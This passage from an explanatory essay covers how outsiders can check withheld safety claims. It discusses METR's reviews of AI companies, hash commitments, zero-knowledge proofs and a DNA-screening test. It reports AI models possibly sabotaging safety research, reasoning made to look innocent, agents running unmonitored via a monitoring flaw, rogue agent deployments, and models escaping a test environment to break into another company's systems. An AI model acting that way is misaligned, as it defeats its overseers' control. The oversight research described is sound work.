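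IBBIS, the custodian, is not fully independent of the research. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS among the contributors, and Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. Both have innocent explanations, since few people have the relevant expertise and an endowment spares IBBIS from asking Microsoft for money every year. Still, anyone who wants to challenge the study has to apply to an organisation that took part in it. A right of appeal to people with no connection to the project would help.

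Some biological AI tools may need similar controls. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes tiers based on a tool's risk, with criteria for legitimate users and ways to verify them. It also argues that managed access makes it possible to oversee how people use a tool. With similar oversight, a custodian of hazardous data could learn whether anyone had tried to reproduce a result.

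### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic assessed whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might contribute to a later catastrophe through sabotage, for instance by undermining safety research or planting hidden weaknesses in code. It judged the risk very low but not negligible. It gave METR the full and redacted versions of its report and asked it to comment publicly on both the argument and the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out on 28 October, ten weeks after the official review began, and assesses the redactions in four ways.

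| Test | Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove? | Fairly small technical passages, each marked in the text |
| Justification | Do its stated reasons hold up? | Yes, the details were open to misuse or commercially sensitive |
| Balance | Does the public lose too much? | No, publishing them would add little or do harm |
| Materiality | Do any redactions affect METR's assessment? | Only two sets |

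The last test is the most useful to an outsider because it shows where the case rests on hidden evidence. One of the two sets of hidden evidence covered the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4 compared with an earlier model, and the other covered how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. On METR's advice, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information privately. METR could not directly verify the computing estimates, so on this point readers have to rely on METR, which had to rely on Anthropic's figures.

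METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look more innocent than it was. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report before publication. However, Anthropic's answers to the list remain unpublished.

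To check those answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could also approach other staff privately, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five of the relevant staff knew of a serious inconsistency, METR would miss it 80 per cent of the time with one interview and about 11 per cent with ten.

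METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with all of its reasoning. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in response. METR's main remaining objection was that a model might pursue bad goals without ever writing them down, so Anthropic's tests could miss them. METR thought this unlikely in such a limited model. Reporting only that METR agreed would have left out this concern, which may matter much more for a later, more capable model.

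Anthropic could also examine METR's review before publication under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic made no changes, and METR understood that the purpose was only to prevent leaks. But that understanding was informal, so it would have been weak protection if the review had been harsh.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR kept more control over the text of its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the companies approved which private facts it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

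METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have made it highly robust against efforts to stop it. The process therefore allowed METR to report unfavorable findings, at least about the four companies as a group.

Any company could have left the process without public notice before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether four companies or six began it. If the companies with the worst results tended to leave, the published findings would make the industry look safer than it was.

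METR lists other compromises. It noted a redaction publicly only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. It objected to redactions only when it felt fairly strongly about them. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says its work depends on good relationships with those companies. One reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

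METR stands by its conclusions despite these compromises, and it disclosed the compromises so readers can take them into account. But neither of its two arrangements was ideal for readers. In 2025, they could see where every redaction was, but the company could review METR's text. In 2026, the companies no longer had the right to approve the text, but some redactions were invisible to readers.

### Three proposals for better terms

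In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues propose a common vocabulary for the levels of access reviewers receive. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that reviewers should work inside AI companies. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* covers the earlier decision of whether researchers should withhold something at all.

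| | Access levels | Embedded assessors | Documented exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Left open | Independent evaluators who declare conflicts of interest | Lead researcher, independent safety reviewer and outside expert |
| What they see | From a model's answers to its inner workings | Whatever comparable company staff can see | The case for withholding the material |
| Time | At least 20 working days | Continuous | Decision lasts until a set date or condition for review |
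| Who redacts | Left open | Company, on narrow grounds | Committee approves each restriction |
| What the public gets | A clearer account of the access | Detailed report at least every quarter | Log entry with the signers' names |

At the lowest access level, reviewers can question the model, including versions without its usual safeguards, and read its reasoning. At the middle level, they can also see details such as the probabilities behind each word of an answer, and train the model further on their own data. At the highest level, they can also examine and change the model's internal workings and read the company's full test reports. According to the paper, no outside evaluator had yet tried this depth of access on a closed commercial model.

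These labels would help readers interpret a claim that reviewers found nothing dangerous. A reviewer who sees only a model's answers could easily miss harmful behaviour set off by a secret trigger, even with all the training data. Reviewers may also miss dangers if they have too little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week.

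Assessors who work inside a company can find faults that its documents would not mention. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting made the agents' activity look as if it came from elsewhere, so much of it could escape monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within a day.

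A second visit showed how much work such reviews can take. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The reviewers planned to spend two days on site but spent six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and used AI tools for much of the work. The tools were often unreliable, and using them cost roughly $400,000. The reviewers could not question the model involved, and OpenAI could redact any private information except an agreed description of the visit's scope and terms.

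Charnock and colleagues want embedded reviewers to have final say over their reports and to state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting a permanent team, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Under Amodei's terms, Anthropic could redact commercially sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. These terms protect a reviewer's conclusions better than the evidence, because Anthropic could honour them and still redact most of the evidence the reviewer found most informative, as it did in METR's assessment of its research speed, published in November 2026.

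*Epistemic Norms* proposes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, controlled access for vetted people, and delayed release. A committee would have to complete every part of its form before approving a restriction. A public log would then record the kinds of material the researchers had withheld, who had signed, and when the committee would reconsider. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members would have to be new.

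An outsider who has not seen the material can still object that the committee lacked independence or that its review date has passed. But the log could create an attention hazard if it described the withheld material too precisely. The lead researcher would also sit on the committee that judged their own request. Nobody has yet tried the full procedure, so its benefits are hypothetical. In a small pilot survey by the proposal's author, none of ten papers on AI alignment cited an independent replication, audit or adversarial test of its central claim, which suggests that outside checking is uncommon.

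### Weak points and proposed remedies

Companies that can choose when to hold a review may pick a time when they expect a good result, as Charnock and colleagues point out in the embedded-assessment paper. Continuous access removes that choice. *Epistemic Norms* proposes randomly selecting which important safety claims an outside team must check, so that researchers cannot steer reviewers towards their strongest work.

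Another remedy is to include a known sceptic. Suppose the sceptic would endorse 60 per cent of sound claims and only 2 per cent of unsound ones. The sceptic's agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 30 and raise the reader's estimate in the invented example from 50 per cent to 97. A refusal would lower it to only 29 per cent, whereas a refusal from the independent reviewer in the table's first row would lower it to 10. A panel therefore benefits from both kinds of reviewer, if it publishes each reviewer's verdict. *Epistemic Norms* recommends appointing devil's advocates. They may find real faults, but their agreement would persuade fewer people than a sceptic's because they never held the opposing view.

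Reviewers who depend on a company for future access have a reason to soften bad news. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded reviewers avoid significant commercial ties and any payment that depends on their findings. Reviewers could also rotate among companies and wait before accepting a job at one they had assessed. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. Rotation is harder to arrange because few people are qualified and each new reviewer has to learn the company's systems. An Illinois law requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. This makes it harder for them to avoid review altogether, but the auditor may still want to be hired again.

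Each additional reviewer adds to the risk of a leak. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 5 per cent with five reviewers and 39 per cent with fifty. Embedded reviewers can work on company laptops in company offices, without taking copies away, which may be safer than sending passwords to people elsewhere. IBBIS sends data to the researchers it approves, so it relies more on choosing them well and on the agreements they sign. Confidentiality agreements also have limits. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a court ordered it to hand over a report by its security consultant. Inspecting every note that reviewers make would give a company more control, but it can discourage them from pursuing an awkward finding.

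Even when a review is well run, the public has to trust the reviewer in place of the company. METR took part in all of the AI reviews described here, and if its staff share a blind spot, its reviews will have it too. Bringing in a second organisation, as happened at OpenAI, reduces this problem if the two reach their judgments separately. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing any disagreements that remain between a company and its reviewers. They also want serious concerns to go to the company's board, and eventually to a government body if nobody else acts.

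Reviewers could also build a record that the public can check. If a restriction has an expiry date, or a custodian declassifies its data, outsiders can eventually compare the evidence with what the reviewers said about it. A reviewer who expects that comparison has more reason to be careful.

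## Checking a claim without revealing the details

Outsiders can sometimes check part of a secret claim themselves instead of relying on a reviewer. The available methods can prove narrow facts related to the claim, but not that the threat is serious. The simplest method proves only that a document existed by a certain date.

### Hash commitments to unpatched flaws

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, which serves as its fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a good fingerprint to the file, or to find two files that share one. An expert can therefore commit to a hidden document in four steps:

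1. Write the document and add a long random number to it.
2. Compute the fingerprint and publish it where other people will keep dated copies.
3. Publish the document and the random number once the danger has passed.
4. Let anyone recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the old one.

The random number prevents outsiders from guessing what was hashed. If a laboratory hashed one sentence naming one of 28 pathogens, an outsider could hash all 28 possible sentences and see which matched. If the laboratory added a 128-bit random number to the sentence before hashing it, the outsider would have to try more than 10^38 versions of each.

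Anthropic uses hash commitments for software flaws that its Claude models find. When the company announced its Mythos model in April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described some unpatched flaws without naming the software and included hashes of the hidden reports. Carlini and colleagues promised to release each report within 135 days of telling the software's maker. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 commitments (Anthropic, 2026). The company had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629.

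Until Anthropic reveals a report, its hash is no evidence of how severe the flaw is. The hash has the same length whether the file describes a flaw in every phone or contains nothing, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the files "could be empty". The ledger shows severity ratings once Anthropic has notified the maker, but readers still have only the company's word for them. A bluffer could publish thousands of hashes as easily as an honest company could, so the hashes have a likelihood ratio close to 1. They count as evidence only to the extent that the prospect of embarrassment at the deadline would deter a bluffer.

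Anthropic warns that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date when it computed or listed the hash. Outsiders can rely only on the date when someone other than Anthropic first saved a copy. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) mentions no random number among the hashed contents, but each file can include a long technical description and a fingerprint of the demonstration code, which would be very hard to guess exactly.

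Six security firms engaged by Anthropic provided better evidence that the flaws are real. They reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94 per cent. However, Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to makers without this check, and says some of those may be false alarms.

### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof can show that hidden material has a certain property. A standard illustration uses a red ball and a green ball, identical except in colour, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls, decides whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. Someone who can see the colours always answers correctly, while someone guessing would get 20 rounds right about once in a million attempts. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ without learning which one is red.

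In the computer version, someone runs a public program on a secret input and produces a proof that the program gave a certain output. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. The proof shows that they add up to 5, but not whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

In March 2026 a Google team used such a proof to support its estimate of what a quantum computer would need to break the elliptic curve that protects bitcoin. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) put the requirement at no more than 1,200 logical qubits (units of error-corrected quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. A second version used more qubits and fewer gates. The team wanted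 defenders to know what an attack would require, but feared that publishing its circuits, the detailed lists of operations, would help attackers. It also worried that an estimate without evidence could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

The proof covers one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. A public program ran the secret circuit on 9,024 test inputs and counted the qubits and gates. It generated the inputs from the circuit itself, so the team could not choose easy ones. If the circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most

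0.99^9024, or less than 1 in 10^39.

The chance has to be that small because otherwise a cheat could keep making trivial changes to a faulty circuit until one version got a set of tests it could pass.

Readers can work out the cost of the whole attack from there. It performs the step 28 times, and each time needs about 197,000 extra gates to look up values in a table. With the proof's limit of 2.7 million gates per step, the total is

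28 × (2,700,000 + 197,000) ≈ 81 million gates,

which is within the published 90 million. The proof doesn't cover Google's more striking claim, that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a key in about 9 to 12 minutes. That depends on assumptions about future hardware, which engineers can dispute in the usual way.

Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that the proof revealed two features of their design, both common in earlier work. Within weeks, Trail of Bits, the firm that had tested the AMD flaws in 2018, found a more serious problem. Bugs in Google's checking program let the firm forge a proof of a better circuit. The firm set the forged circuit's Toffoli gate count to zero, but it could have chosen a more believable number. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. People who accept a zero-knowledge proof still have to trust the software that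 checks it, and the firm could find these bugs only because Google had published the program's code.

### Two months of secrecy

Google kept its design secret, but about two months later Schrottenloher (2026) published a full design in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. It used about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. The published design also gave outsiders a reason to believe Google's estimate without relying on the checking program.

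In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other research teams to use zero-knowledge proofs too. Craig Gidney, one of their co-authors on the Google paper, now disagrees. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that the team had already published the key technique in a paper on another subject. He also thinks such proofs attract people to the problem, encourage them by showing that a solution exists, and show a violent adversary whom to threaten. He concludes that researchers "should just publish openly".

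Gidney wrote that the paper had directly led to a public contest on the same calculation. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes such a contest, in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents improved a circuit in public. By 26 July, the best entry's qubit count multiplied by its gate count was half of Google's figure, though the two circuits did slightly different tasks. People would also have improved an openly published circuit, perhaps even faster, so the contest is weak evidence that the proof did more harm than publication would have. But two months of secrecy probably protected nobody, because no quantum computer could have run the attack in that time.

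### Claims that a computer cannot check

Google could use this method because an ordinary computer can run its circuit and check the answers. This is unusual even in quantum computing, since most quantum circuits are too hard to simulate. The method might also work for the encryption weaknesses that AI companies withheld in December 2026, if a program could measure how much computation the attack requires.

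A program cannot test whether a virus spreads between people, so someone still has to watch the experiment. In 2013, the botulinum team could perhaps have proved that its hidden sequence differed from every known toxin's by a stated amount, because comparing sequences is a calculation. But it could not have proved that the sequence came from its bacterium or that existing antitoxins failed, and that last claim turned out to be wrong. Similarly, a company could prove that it had averaged novices' test scores correctly, but not that the participants were novices or that its staff had recorded the scores honestly.

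### Orders for the 1918 influenza virus

Researchers can sometimes test a dangerous weakness with a harmless stand-in. In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested whether DNA suppliers would stop a suspicious customer from obtaining the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. They ordered fragments of its genetic material from 38 suppliers, using a pseudonym and the address of an organisation with no laboratory. Esvelt told a US Senate committee that the FBI had approved the test (*Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, 2024). According to a University of Nebraska Medical Center summary, the results describe screening in October 2023.

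Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers shipped the fragments. Each fragment was legal and harmless by itself. The team used harmless DNA that behaves the same way in the laboratory to check that the pieces would have fitted together, without assembling the fragments themselves. Only one of the 36 suppliers asked for proof of authorisation, because it had recognised ricin, which the team had also ordered. It shipped the influenza fragments without comment. Several weeks after law enforcement was due to speak to the suppliers, the team tested eight US firms again, and all eight shipped.

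Edison and colleagues also report objections from several members of the industry's trade group, who said they had detected the sequences but shipped them because the pieces were legal and individually harmless. Some added that they would lose customers to less careful rivals if they demanded authorisation. According to Esvelt, the group has asked Congress to regulate the industry. The test could not distinguish suppliers that missed the sequences from those that noticed and shipped anyway, so the 95 per cent figure measures how the whole system of rules and incentives performed, not how good the screening software was.

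Suppliers can also reasonably ask what counts as passing. *Progress Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes the official guidance as ambiguous and the companies' systems as very different, and calls for a common set of tests. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* planned another round of testing for 2024 and 2025, under a framework developed with suppliers, law enforcement and biosecurity experts. Agreed rules would make the results harder to dismiss, but suppliers who know a test is coming may be more careful than usual.

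The exercise tested only one obstacle to an attack. Producing an infectious virus from DNA takes further skill, and Edison and colleagues think the 1918 virus is unlikely to cause a pandemic today because related strains have given people some immunity. They did not test Chinese suppliers, which by one estimate have 40 per cent of the market. Still, the count is useful to anyone estimating how many people could obtain a dangerous virus's DNA, a question on which Righetti's experts disagreed. Attackers can also learn from it that the controls are weak. The team warned the suppliers privately and waited more than 90 days before going public.

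### Sealed forecasts and expiry dates

An insider can write a probability and the reasons for it in a file, publish the file's hash, and release the file on a fixed date so that others can score the estimate. If the probability is safe to share, the insider can publish it immediately and seal only the reasons.

Anthropic's ledger comes close to this. Each hashed file includes the severity ratings available at the time. When Anthropic reveals a flaw, it shows the outside firm's sealed rating beside any later revision, so readers can see how well the first judgment held up. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases. The software makers' ratings would be a stronger test, because Anthropic did not hire the makers.

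Sealed forecasts are easy to fake if the forecaster can choose which ones to open. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so someone could seal all 1,024 and later reveal only the correct one. A public ledger prevents this if everyone knows how many forecasts each forecaster has sealed and counts the unopened ones as failures. Anthropic keeps the hashes of withdrawn findings on its list, which at least lets readers count them.

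Catastrophes are too rare to test forecasts against, but insiders can also forecast the smaller events on which their estimates depend. Suppose they seal 40 forecasts, each giving a 20 per cent chance that someone else will independently make a particular withheld discovery within two years. If the forecasts are sound, about eight of the discoveries should be made again. If the events are also independent of one another, the chance of 16 or more is below 1 in 300, so that result would strongly suggest that the insiders underestimate how quickly others make the discoveries they withhold. It would not show whether they are also wrong about the chance of a pandemic.

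Fixed dates also limit how long insiders can avoid a check. An automatic disclosure date like Anthropic's 135-day limit would be reckless for a pathogen, because no company could patch it. Those who keep its details secret could instead set a review date, when any extension would need the agreement of someone independent. Reviewers with access could open the forecasts privately and publish only the scores.

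| Method | What outsiders can verify | What it leaks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | A file existed by the date others saved its hash | Almost nothing before the reveal | Seconds of computing |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A calculation on hidden data gave the stated result | That a solution exists, and who has it | Specialist programming and heavy computing |
| Stand-in test | How a real defence handled a harmless substitute | That the defence is weak, if it fails | Official approval, and evidence that the substitute resembles the threat |
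| Sealed forecast with a fixed date | How accurate the insiders were | Little until the date, then whatever they open | Often years of waiting |

Hash commitments can also make human review easier. If a reviewer publishes the hash of the report they examined, anyone can tell whether the version a company later releases is different. Scientists could use a hash to prove that they had a discovery first, which would let them share it with a rival laboratory without losing the credit, as the botulinum team could have done in 2013.
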